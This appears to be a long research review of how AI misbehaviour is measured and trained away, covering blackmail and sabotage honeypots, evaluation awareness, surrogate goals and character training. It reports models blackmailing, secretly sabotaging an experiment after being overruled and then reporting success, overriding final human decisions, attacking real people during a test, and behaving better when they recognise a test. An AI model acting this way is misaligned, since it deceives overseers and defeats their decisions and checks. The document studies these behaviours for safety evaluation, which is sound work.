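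The blackmail test was saturated for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in the project. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0% or 1% in every condition, even when told that all strategies were acceptable or that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, so the test can still measure improvement in some models. A score of 0% can also be misleading. Qwen 2.5 7B never committed blackmail, apparently because it couldn't carry out the plan, but it leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

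### Training the behaviour away

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its models out of this behaviour. Most of the experiments used older models, whose original training ended before the 2025 study came out and so could not have included descriptions of the test. The main measure averaged results from three honeypots, which are tests that tempt the model to misbehave. The three covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

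| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the model resisting | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses written under an ethical instruction | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good conduct in nearly identical situations had little effect. Training worked much better when the model wrote the responses with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. This method is close to the context distillation that Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, except that Anthropic also discarded any response in which the model misbehaved, so the trained model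 could do better than the prompted model that wrote the responses. Comparing the 3% with Sonnet 4's own rate when it has the same instructions in its prompt during the test would show whether it did.

In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the model only discusses it. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to act without human approval more often. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. A model trained on answers that skipped the rewriting step misbehaved in 19% of runs, only slightly less often than the original model, so the topic of the conversations alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

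The results of training on the two kinds of data differed most in situations unlike the honeypots. In an automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on imitation honeypots did not reduce misconduct. Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such honeypots, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. After such training, researchers could no longer infer much from a score of zero about the wider problem that the blackmail scenario was meant to represent.

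A third approach used documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them written to resemble the honeypots. This lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits lasted through later RL. The researchers tracked results on the honeypots, the audit and a set of questions about the constitution. None of these evaluations measures coding or mathematical ability, so they would not reveal an alignment tax like the one seen with InstructGPT.

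heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the other model trained on imitation honeypots, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than later models' scores.

Researchers have since found other failures in models that pass the blackmail test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put each of 12 models in charge of a fictional AI experiment that the model had objected to. The project lead had overruled the objection and told the model that the decision was final. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and then reporting success. Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and GPT-5.5 in seven, but they always told the team. All three had scored 0%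 on blackmail. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, so the figures don't rank the models fairly. They do show that a model that doesn't blackmail may still override a direct instruction in another situation.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in use. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at rate *m* in the rest:

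measured rate = (1 − a) × m

In this invented example, the instruction and the training do nothing except make the test easier to recognise.

| Condition | Recognises the test | Misbehaves when unaware | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Prompted | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Trained | 90% | 40% | 4% |

The model would still misbehave with users 40% of the time, but a researcher would conclude that the prompt had nearly solved the problem and that training had done equally well. Comparing the trained model with the prompted one doesn't reveal the error, because the error affects both scores.

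An experiment by peralice suggests that recognition alone can now have such an effect. In the experiment, peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the top of one task's prompt. The line doesn't forbid anything, yet Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice chose the line because it was the most telling in earlier experiments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests.

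By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

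A prompted baseline that prohibits a behaviour usually also reveals the purpose of the test. For example, an instruction not to tamper with unit tests hints at what the examiner is looking for. To separate the effect of the request from the effect of the hint, a researcher could add a third prompt that names the purpose without asking for good behaviour, such as "This task measures whether agents tamper with tests." If this prompt reduces tampering as much as the prohibition does, the prompted score is weak evidence of how well the prohibition would work for customers.

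Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, suspicion made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test and in four of the eight in which it did not.

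Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or evaluation awareness. Anthropic's published measurements don't resolve such disputes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers using tools that read the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

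Researchers often look for signs that a model has recognised a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that allow other systems to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. If written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to whether a model has recognised a test, discarding the runs in which it mentions one will leave many in which it recognised one without saying so.

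Developers can check a model's behaviour in real use without having to know what it is thinking. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track directly how behaviour differs between tests and production, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. For a prompted baseline, this would mean comparing the plain, prompted and trained models on ordinary customer tasks as well as on the test. Developers can also reject training methods that raise evaluation awareness, a safeguard that also appears in the work on automated alignment researchers.

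## Surrogate goals: a behaviour that prompting implements badly

The prompts in the cheating and blackmail tests prohibited a behaviour, so the ideal score was zero. A surrogate goal is harder to ask for, because the model has to respond to one odd kind of threat exactly as it would have responded to an ordinary one, and otherwise behave as before. An experiment published in April 2026 compared four ways of getting language models to do this. A single prompt matched the target behaviour worst and did badly on most of the tests for side effects. But the method with the fewest side effects also consisted of prompts, so the results did not clearly favour training.

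### What a surrogate goal is for

Suppose an AI agent negotiates for a business owner, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about the business unless the agent suspends the business's campaign. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the business suffers. Now suppose the owner has made the agent care just as much about the rival burning $100 of the rival's own money. The rival can threaten to do that instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the business is unharmed.

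Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and so decides to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal should not affect her life unless someone threatens to make one.

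This is one of Baumann's conditions for a good surrogate goal: it must not interfere with other goals when nobody is making threats. Another is that it should make threats neither more nor less attractive. The reason is easiest to see from the rival's side. If the agent gives in with probability p, the demand is worth D to the rival, and carrying out the threat costs C, a rival that always follows through can expect to gain:

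p × D − (1 − p) × C

Suppose D is $300 and C is $100. If the agent gives in to ordinary threats 40% of the time, each one is worth $60 to the rival. If it gives in to money-burning threats only 30% of the time, each is worth $20, and the rival will go back to threatening the business. If it gives in to them 50% of the time, each is worth $100, and the owner has made extortion more profitable. The agent therefore has to give in to both kinds of threat with the same probability.

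In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this property "concession equivalence" and notes that an agent can have it without any broad change to its preferences. The Center also allows a small deviation in the threatener's favour, to compensate for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about the surrogate.

The agenda treats surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One objection is that an owner who knows that failed negotiations have become less harmful may bargain harder, and other parties who expect this may refuse to go along. The theory is still developing. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) finds that letting the parties also pay each other substantially increases the frequency and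 size of such improvements in randomly generated games. The experiment tested only whether a language model can be made to behave as the idea requires, and did not address these strategic questions.

### The scenarios and the four methods

The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which people then checked in two rounds and usually had to correct. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

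Even the starting models needed a long prompt. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. This would have made the task trivial, because a model that always refuses already treats both kinds of threat alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told every model to act rationally for its user, ignore silly or empty threats, and give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. The "plain" condition is a model with these instructions but no surrogate goal.

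They then tried four ways of adding the goal:

- **One prompt.** Extra instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 identically to a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. They also tell it to disregard all this in any other situation, and give about 20 short texts labelled to show when the instructions apply.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money. If it does, a second prompt has the model rewrite the text with an ordinary threat of the same cost. The model then answers the rewritten text under the usual instructions.
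- **Three steps with a trained translator.** The same procedure, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.
- **End-to-end fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

Fine-tuning required examples of good responses to money-burning threats. The simplest source was the model's own responses to the matching ordinary threats, so the model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about, say, rumours and lost customers. This worked surprisingly well, even though the mismatch could have confused the model, and it worked better than training on responses from the more capable GPT-4. The training data also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged, and pointless threats, which the model learned to refuse.

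The researchers revised the single prompt over a few rounds after reading the models' reasoning, which showed, for example, that some models had taken "burning money" to mean wasting it. But the target behaviour is awkward to describe in a prompt. A model that gives in to a particular ordinary threat 25% of the time should also give in to the surrogate version 25% of the time. A worked example shows one answer rather than a probability, and the right probability differs from model to model. Fine-tuning can teach that probability through many sampled responses. The three-step method avoids the problem because the model ends up answering an ordinary threat, and so gives in at its ordinary rate.

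### Comparing two probabilities

The main measure was the mean squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, averaged over the scenarios:

average of (p_surrogate, after − p_ordinary, before)²

The first probability is for the surrogate threat after the method is applied, and the second is for the ordinary threat before it is applied. Comparing overall rates would not have been enough. If a model used to give in to one of two threats and refuse the other, and now did the opposite, its overall rate would still be 50%, but its mean squared difference would be 1, the worst possible value.

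The researchers estimated these probabilities by sampling 20 responses to each version of each scenario. Sampling error makes two identical probabilities look different. If both are 50%, the squared difference between their estimates will average 0.025. The square root of that is about 0.16, so an unchanged model would seem to have shifted by about 16 percentage points. Squaring makes every chance difference positive, so these differences do not cancel out when averaged over more scenarios.

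The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the noise. If x and y are the two measured rates and n is the number of responses behind each, the corrected figure for one scenario is:

(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(n − 1)

Say a model gave in to the ordinary threat in 8 of 20 responses and to the surrogate threat in 11 of 20. The raw squared difference is 0.0225, and subtracting the two corrections, which total about 0.0257, gives about −0.003. The estimate has to be able to go negative to be right on average, even though the true squared difference can't. A negative result means that the observed difference is no larger than chance would produce.

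Fine-tuning did best on this measure, the three-step method was a close second, and the single prompt was much worse. In its basic form, the three-step method involves no training. It gives an untrained model the same job in smaller pieces. So although the single prompt's low score suggests, by the rule of thumb, that the surrogate goal is a good target for training, better prompting can achieve much of the same improvement with extra calls to the model. A prompted baseline with only one block of instructions can understate what prompts can do, however carefully it is worded.

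### The tests for side effects

A surrogate goal is supposed to not change any other behaviour, so the researchers tested much more than the target behaviour. The table summarises their results. The fine-tuning column covers only GPT-3.5, and the other columns cover several models.

| Test | One prompt | Three steps | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats: match to the old response | Much worse | Close second | Best |
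| Ordinary threats: response unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Pointless threats: no more giving in | Inconsistent | Good | Generally good |
| No threat: change in behaviour | A little over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without | 1–5% | About 9% |
| MMLU, MATH and HumanEval | Large losses for some models | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| TruthfulQA | Lower for a few models | No loss found | No loss found |
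| Persona statements | Small changes, many more refusals from GPT-4 | Unaffected | Little or no change |

The same corrected measure was used to compare responses to ordinary threats before and after each method was applied. The estimates for fine-tuning and the three-step method were both negative, so neither showed a detectable change. The single prompt changed these responses even though it included an instruction to react to all other threats as before.

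A model could pass the main test by ignoring what is threatened and looking only at how much the threatener would spend. Such a model would also give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas. Giving in to these is always a mistake, so the researchers measured the raw change in how often the model did so and counted only an increase as a loss.

**Scenarios without threats.** An agent that cares about money being burned might try to stop it even when nobody is making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. To test for this, GPT-4 wrote 1,216 separate scenarios. Someone means to burn the money in 266 of them, and the risk is accidental in the other 950. Some are deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. Saving the money may or may not be sensible in each scenario, so the researchers measured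 any change in the model's choice, for better or worse.

Fine-tuning lost its lead on scenarios in which money burns without a threat. It changed behaviour by about 9%, compared with a little over 5% for the single prompt when the model reasoned before answering, and between 1% and 5% for the three-step method. This may be because the training data contained no such scenarios, though it did include ordinary and pointless threats, on which behaviour held up well. Adding scenarios in which money burns without a threat might reduce the change, but the researchers would then need new ones for testing.

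The 9% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The fine-tuned models in this comparison were also given the single prompt, so the prompt may have caused some of the change. The percentages are also root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large changes. A figure of 10% could mean that every probability moved by ten percentage points, which an owner might accept, or that the model reversed itself completely in one scenario out of a hundred and stayed the same in the rest, which the owner might not accept.

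**Ability.** The researchers drew ten questions from each category of MMLU (570 questions) and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems (350 questions). They also used all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse but did not harm GPT-4, a model of similar ability. From a quick look at the responses, the researchers attributed most of Claude's loss to refusals, which they counted as wrong answers. The instructions about threats and extortion had apparently made it more reluctant to answer unrelated questions. Different wording might fix this over-refusal.

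Fine-tuning and the three-step method had effects close to the smallest that these tests could detect. But a HumanEval score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the researchers reported no non-inferiority margin.

**Truthfulness and personality.** On 654 questions from TruthfulQA, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The last test measured whether models agreed with statements that express traits such as narcissism or a desire for power. The researchers picked 22 traits and 100 statements for each, but kept a statement only if every combination of model and method gave a valid answer, which left 197 of the 2,200. Almost a quarter of those were about willingness to defer to experts, and none were about extraversion or wanting wealth. The small changes on this test are therefore poor evidence that the models' expressed values stayed the same. The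 refusals were more informative, because GPT-4 refused far more often with the single prompt.

If the researchers had run these tests only on the trained model, they would have found a 9% change in behaviour in scenarios without threats and might have rejected fine-tuning. But without written reasoning, the prompt changed behaviour in these scenarios by more than 10%, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances. A developer who chooses prompting to avoid the side effects of training may get worse ones, so the prompted baseline needs the same regression check as the trained model.

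### How far the results carry

The researchers did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, in April 2024, through a service that gave them little control over the training. GPT-3.5 was also the model on which the three-step method worked least well. Only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results, because the model often refused to rewrite the threats. The basic three-step method and end-to-end fine-tuning therefore can't be reliably compared on the same model. The version with the trained translator allows a fairer comparison, because it also used GPT-3.5, but only 30 scenarios were left to test it.

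All the models tested are far behind those of late 2026, and a current model might follow the single prompt much better. But the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of explanation in the prompt. This was an informal impression of how models do at research on the theory, which is harder than answering a threat. Settling the matter would require rerunning the experiment. In mid-2026 the center's own work on models instead examined whether they make commitments that would rule out such agreements later. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress as limited by a shortage of staff.

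The scenarios are also simpler than real disputes. Every money-burning threat has an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the agent can only give in or refuse. The researchers mention cases where the right response would be much harder to define. An ordinary threat might involve a third party whom the surrogate threat doesn't affect. The target might also be able to fight back, for example by running positive ads to counter negative ones, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be when someone is burning banknotes. For such cases, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with and without the surrogate goal.

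That would also test the assumption that threateners will switch to threatening the surrogate goal instead of the original one. Baumann points out that this depends on what the threatener believes about the agent's goals. If the threatener thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff, it will threaten the original goal, and the agent will be no better off. A model that matches the two probabilities perfectly in 101 written scenarios has therefore met only one of the conditions for a surrogate goal to work.

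### Side effects of prompts on other tasks

Later research has found similar but smaller effects in newer models, from requests much more ordinary than the single prompt's long, strange instructions. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved, extracted five requirements from each successful answer, such as its length, style and keywords, and gave the model the same problems again with these requirements added. The model's original answers already met the requirements, so adding them should have made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems, 92.6% of the programming problems and 85.0% of the questions that combine facts from several documents. Most other models had larger losses.

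These losses are partly a selection effect, because the score counts only problems that the model got right the first time, and some of those successes were lucky. To control for this, Qi and colleagues tested six smaller models on mathematics problems reworded to be as long as the versions with requirements, but with nothing new added.

| Model | Longer wording only | Five requirements added |
|---|---|---|
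| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |

Qi and colleagues call the drop from longer wording negligible, but it accounts for about half of the total loss for Qwen3 32B and more than two thirds for Qwen2.5 14B. The requirements themselves also did some harm on all six models, though less than the full drop in the headline scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the six, so longer wording may explain part of its loss too.

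In another of their tests, the models had to include between one and 16 given keywords in their answers to mathematics problems. They obeyed more than 94% of these requests on average, but kept only 84% of their correct solutions. Checking only for the keywords would have missed this loss. Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the requirements second did not reliably help. Similarly, stating in the surrogate-goal prompt that it applied only to money-burning threats did not limit its effects to those threats.

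Two other papers have similar findings. *SciMIF* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 were generally less accurate on scientific questions that came with extra requirements. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) analysed many system prompts and found that the parts assigning the model a role, a style or a way of behaving tended to be associated with lower accuracy, while some other parts were associated with higher accuracy. This is awkward for prompted baselines because a prompt that asks for a behaviour consists largely of the kinds of instruction associated with lower accuracy.

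All of these tests check for losses that someone thought of in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for others. Two versions of a model write long answers to the same prompts, and a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the versions. Another language model then uses that description to guess which version wrote each answer in a new set. The method keeps only the differences that pass a statistical test, corrected for the number tried.

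To test the method, Pope and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and asked it about subjects connected with the other 35. On average, the method identified the persona from 65% of these unrelated subjects. Some spread is unsurprising, because the prompts did not tell the model to keep the persona to relevant topics, and side effects between personas matter more when developers train the personas into a model. Still, the result shows how much a test with one-word answers can miss. Two models may both agree with a statement but justify it quite differently, and the persona test in the surrogate-goal experiment would have recorded no change.

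The search can find a difference only if some of the prompts elicit it. A general collection of questions would probably never mention burning banknotes, so it would not have revealed the effect of fine-tuning in the scenarios without threats. The researchers found that effect because they asked where a new aversion to burning money might cause trouble and wrote 1,216 scenarios to test this.

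## Character training: trained and prompted personas compared

Character training is fine-tuning that gives a model a lasting personality, manner or set of values. Nathan Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from prompting a model to write as a burnt-out employee, for example, because training changes the weights and so the model's default behaviour. Most personas are easy to request in a prompt, so researchers can compare training and prompting on many characters. In a comparison of 11 personas, training usually produced more of the intended character than prompting did. But the side effects were hard to measure, and the prompted scores were low for several reasons.

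### An open method for training a character

Anthropic and OpenAI train characters into their models but have not published the full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open version of the method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some of its 11 characters are mostly about style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and mathematical ones. Others concern values. One puts the good of humanity first (called "flourishing" in the paper and "goodness" in later work), one is loving, and one is misaligned, hiding harmful intentions behind advice that sounds helpful.

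The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution for the character, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as teacher and answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same questions without it. Training then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the student's own answers less likely.
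3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these texts. Maiya and colleagues call this step introspection.

Step 2 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each question, with the teacher's answer y⁺ and the student's original answer y⁻, the main part of the loss is:

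loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

π is the probability given by the model in training, π₀ is the probability given by the original student, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 10 and lowers that of the student's by 10, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

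This step resembles context distillation, except that the teacher is a more capable model than the student. On Interconnects, Lambert, who worked on the project, describes the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, as excellent at following the instructions to play each character. The student may beat its own prompted score by copying a model that plays the part better. Comparing the trained student with the prompted one is still fair for a developer choosing between them, but the result includes the benefit of a better teacher.

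### When users ask the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 requests, then repeated the requests with one of eight instructions to stop acting, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained to recognise the 11 characters, predicted which one had produced each answer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 1 if every prediction is right and about 0.09 for random guessing.

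Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores. Tests with hostile users on AxBench's concepts had a similar result.

However, a model should not always stay in character when given these instructions. One of the eight tells the model to respond only in the way that "feels most like you", which a model trained to be sarcastic can follow by being sarcastic. But another tells it to try very hard to respond neutrally, and a sarcastic reply would violate that instruction. A developer may want a model trained to be honest to stay honest despite such a request, but a user who asks a sarcastic model for a plain answer should usually get one. A high score on this test can therefore mean that the character is durable, that the model has become worse at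 following instructions, or both. Maiya and colleagues did not test instruction-following separately.

In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, and a trained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". With distillation alone, the F1 scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Adding introspection raised them to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. This shows that introspection made the character more persistent, but the test did not include prompted models.

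Maiya and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of answers for coherence. It chose the trained model's answer over the prompted model's in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The Gemma figure has a standard error of about six points, so there may be no difference for that model. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the teacher's answers, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity, and they recommend checking the results with human raters.

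### Losses on tests of ability

For three of the characters, Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests before and after training. Two of the tests have not come up before. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a word such as "it" refers to, and ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions. The table gives most of the results for two of the models, in per cent.

| Model and character | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
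|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, goodness | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, goodness | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

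Maiya and colleagues are too generous in concluding that character training reduces ability only for the misaligned character, whose constitution encourages subtly misleading answers. Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both the goodness and the loving characters, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. Llama with the goodness character scored one to three points lower on all five tests. The MMLU scores have standard errors of more than three points, so this check could easily miss a loss of that size.

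All three Qwen characters also gained between 8 and 11 points on WinoGrande. Kindness and malice are unlikely to both make a model better at working out what a pronoun refers to, so something common to all the training probably changed how Qwen handles the test. This could also explain the losses on TruthfulQA. A compute-matched baseline, trained by the same method on a bland constitution, would help separate the effect of the character from that of the training.

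The researchers did not run these tests on prompted models. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. It reports that worked examples in the prompt strongly produced the intended personality traits, with minimal loss of ability.

### How pairwise judgements become Elo scores

Training a model to be funny could also make it less kind. To look for such effects, Kumar, Sutradhar and colleagues (2026), in *Side Effects of Character Training*, scored 11 trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on all 11 constitutions. They then scored the original Qwen in the same way, with each constitution in turn as its system prompt. They used EigenBench, a scoring method from the 2025 paper of the same name by Chang, Piff and colleagues. Two researchers worked on both papers.

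EigenBench gives two models the same dilemma without telling them what it will measure. A third model, the judge, reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and then picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and if its preference reverses, the result counts as a tie.

A statistical model then estimates a strength s for each model in the eyes of each judge. When judge i compares models j and k, the chances of the three results are in these proportions:

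j wins : k wins : tie = s_ij : s_ik : λ_i √(s_ij × s_ik)

λ_i measures how readily the judge declares ties. If the strengths are 4 and 1 and λ_i is 1, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 2, so j wins 57% of the time, k wins 14%, and 29% are ties.

From the strengths, EigenBench calculates T_ij, the share of the time that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best of all. It combines the judges' views with this equation:

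t_j = Σ t_i × T_ij

Each judge's judgments are weighted by its own score, on the assumption that a kinder model, for example, is a better judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues picture this as a process in which each judge passes its role to the model whose answer it ranks highest. In the long run, t_j is the share of the time that model j spends as judge.

In an invented example with two models, A chooses its own answer 70% of the time and B chooses A's answer 60% of the time. Solving the equation gives A two thirds of the total and B one third. The last step converts these shares to Elo scores, where N is the number of models:

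Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t_j)

A scores 1550 and B scores 1430, a lead of 120 points, which means A's share is twice B's. Kumar and colleagues report scores relative to the original Qwen, so a gain of 156 points means about two and a half times Qwen's share.

In a test on kindness, Chang and colleagues found that models' judgements differed from people's about as much as people's differed from one another. But the scale has no maximum, so we can't tell from a score how much room is left for improvement. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the run. The trained and prompted tables come from separate runs with different sets of models, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

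### Eleven characters on eleven scales

Training raised the score for the intended character by 156 points on average. The largest gains were for sycophancy (241), humour (226) and the mathematical character (223), and the smallest was for goodness (15). Prompts were very effective for humour, nonchalance, poeticism and sarcasm. They were much less effective for the loving and misaligned characters, and the mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points.

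By the rule of thumb about low prompted scores, the mathematical character is an excellent target for training, which produced the character when describing it in a prompt did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some characters are harder to achieve through a prompt. The test may also have put the prompt at a disadvantage. All the scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should hide data from city officials, and the constitution asks for mathematical ideas only where they are relevant, so a prompted model might sensibly have left them out. Kumar and colleagues accept that these scenarios may not suit the mathematical and poetic characters. A prompt with worked examples might also have done better.

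The loving character shows how much the prompted baseline can vary between models. Chang and colleagues had earlier tested this character on Llama 3.1 8B, where prompting worked as well as training: the unmodified model scored 1426, compared with 1579 with the constitution in its prompt and 1573 after character training. The loving prompt's weak result on Qwen may therefore reflect the model or the scenarios rather than the difficulty of prompting for a loving manner.

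Qwen scored low when prompted to play the misaligned character because its earlier training counteracted the prompt. In one scenario, another AI has been altering its own training records and asks for help in deceiving its developers. Even when prompted to be subtly harmful, Qwen recommended a transparent process that the developers could monitor. It also scored higher on goodness with this prompt than without a prompt. Fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 115 points. The low prompted score is a sign that earlier safety training worked, and the gain shows that fine-tuning can undo some of it. Misalignment is therefore not the good target that the rule of thumb would suggest.

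Training on the goodness character barely raised the model's goodness score, and training on any of the other ten characters lowered it. Even the loving character lowered the goodness score, and the goodness character made the model less loving. Kumar and colleagues think Qwen's developers had already trained it to be about as good as the test could measure, so almost any further training would make it worse. This is plausible but hard to confirm on a scale without a maximum. Their runs included Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if these scored well above Qwen on goodness, there was room to improve. The training method itself might also cause the losses, whatever the character, which is another reason to train a model on a bland constitution for comparison.

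### Sarcasm and misalignment

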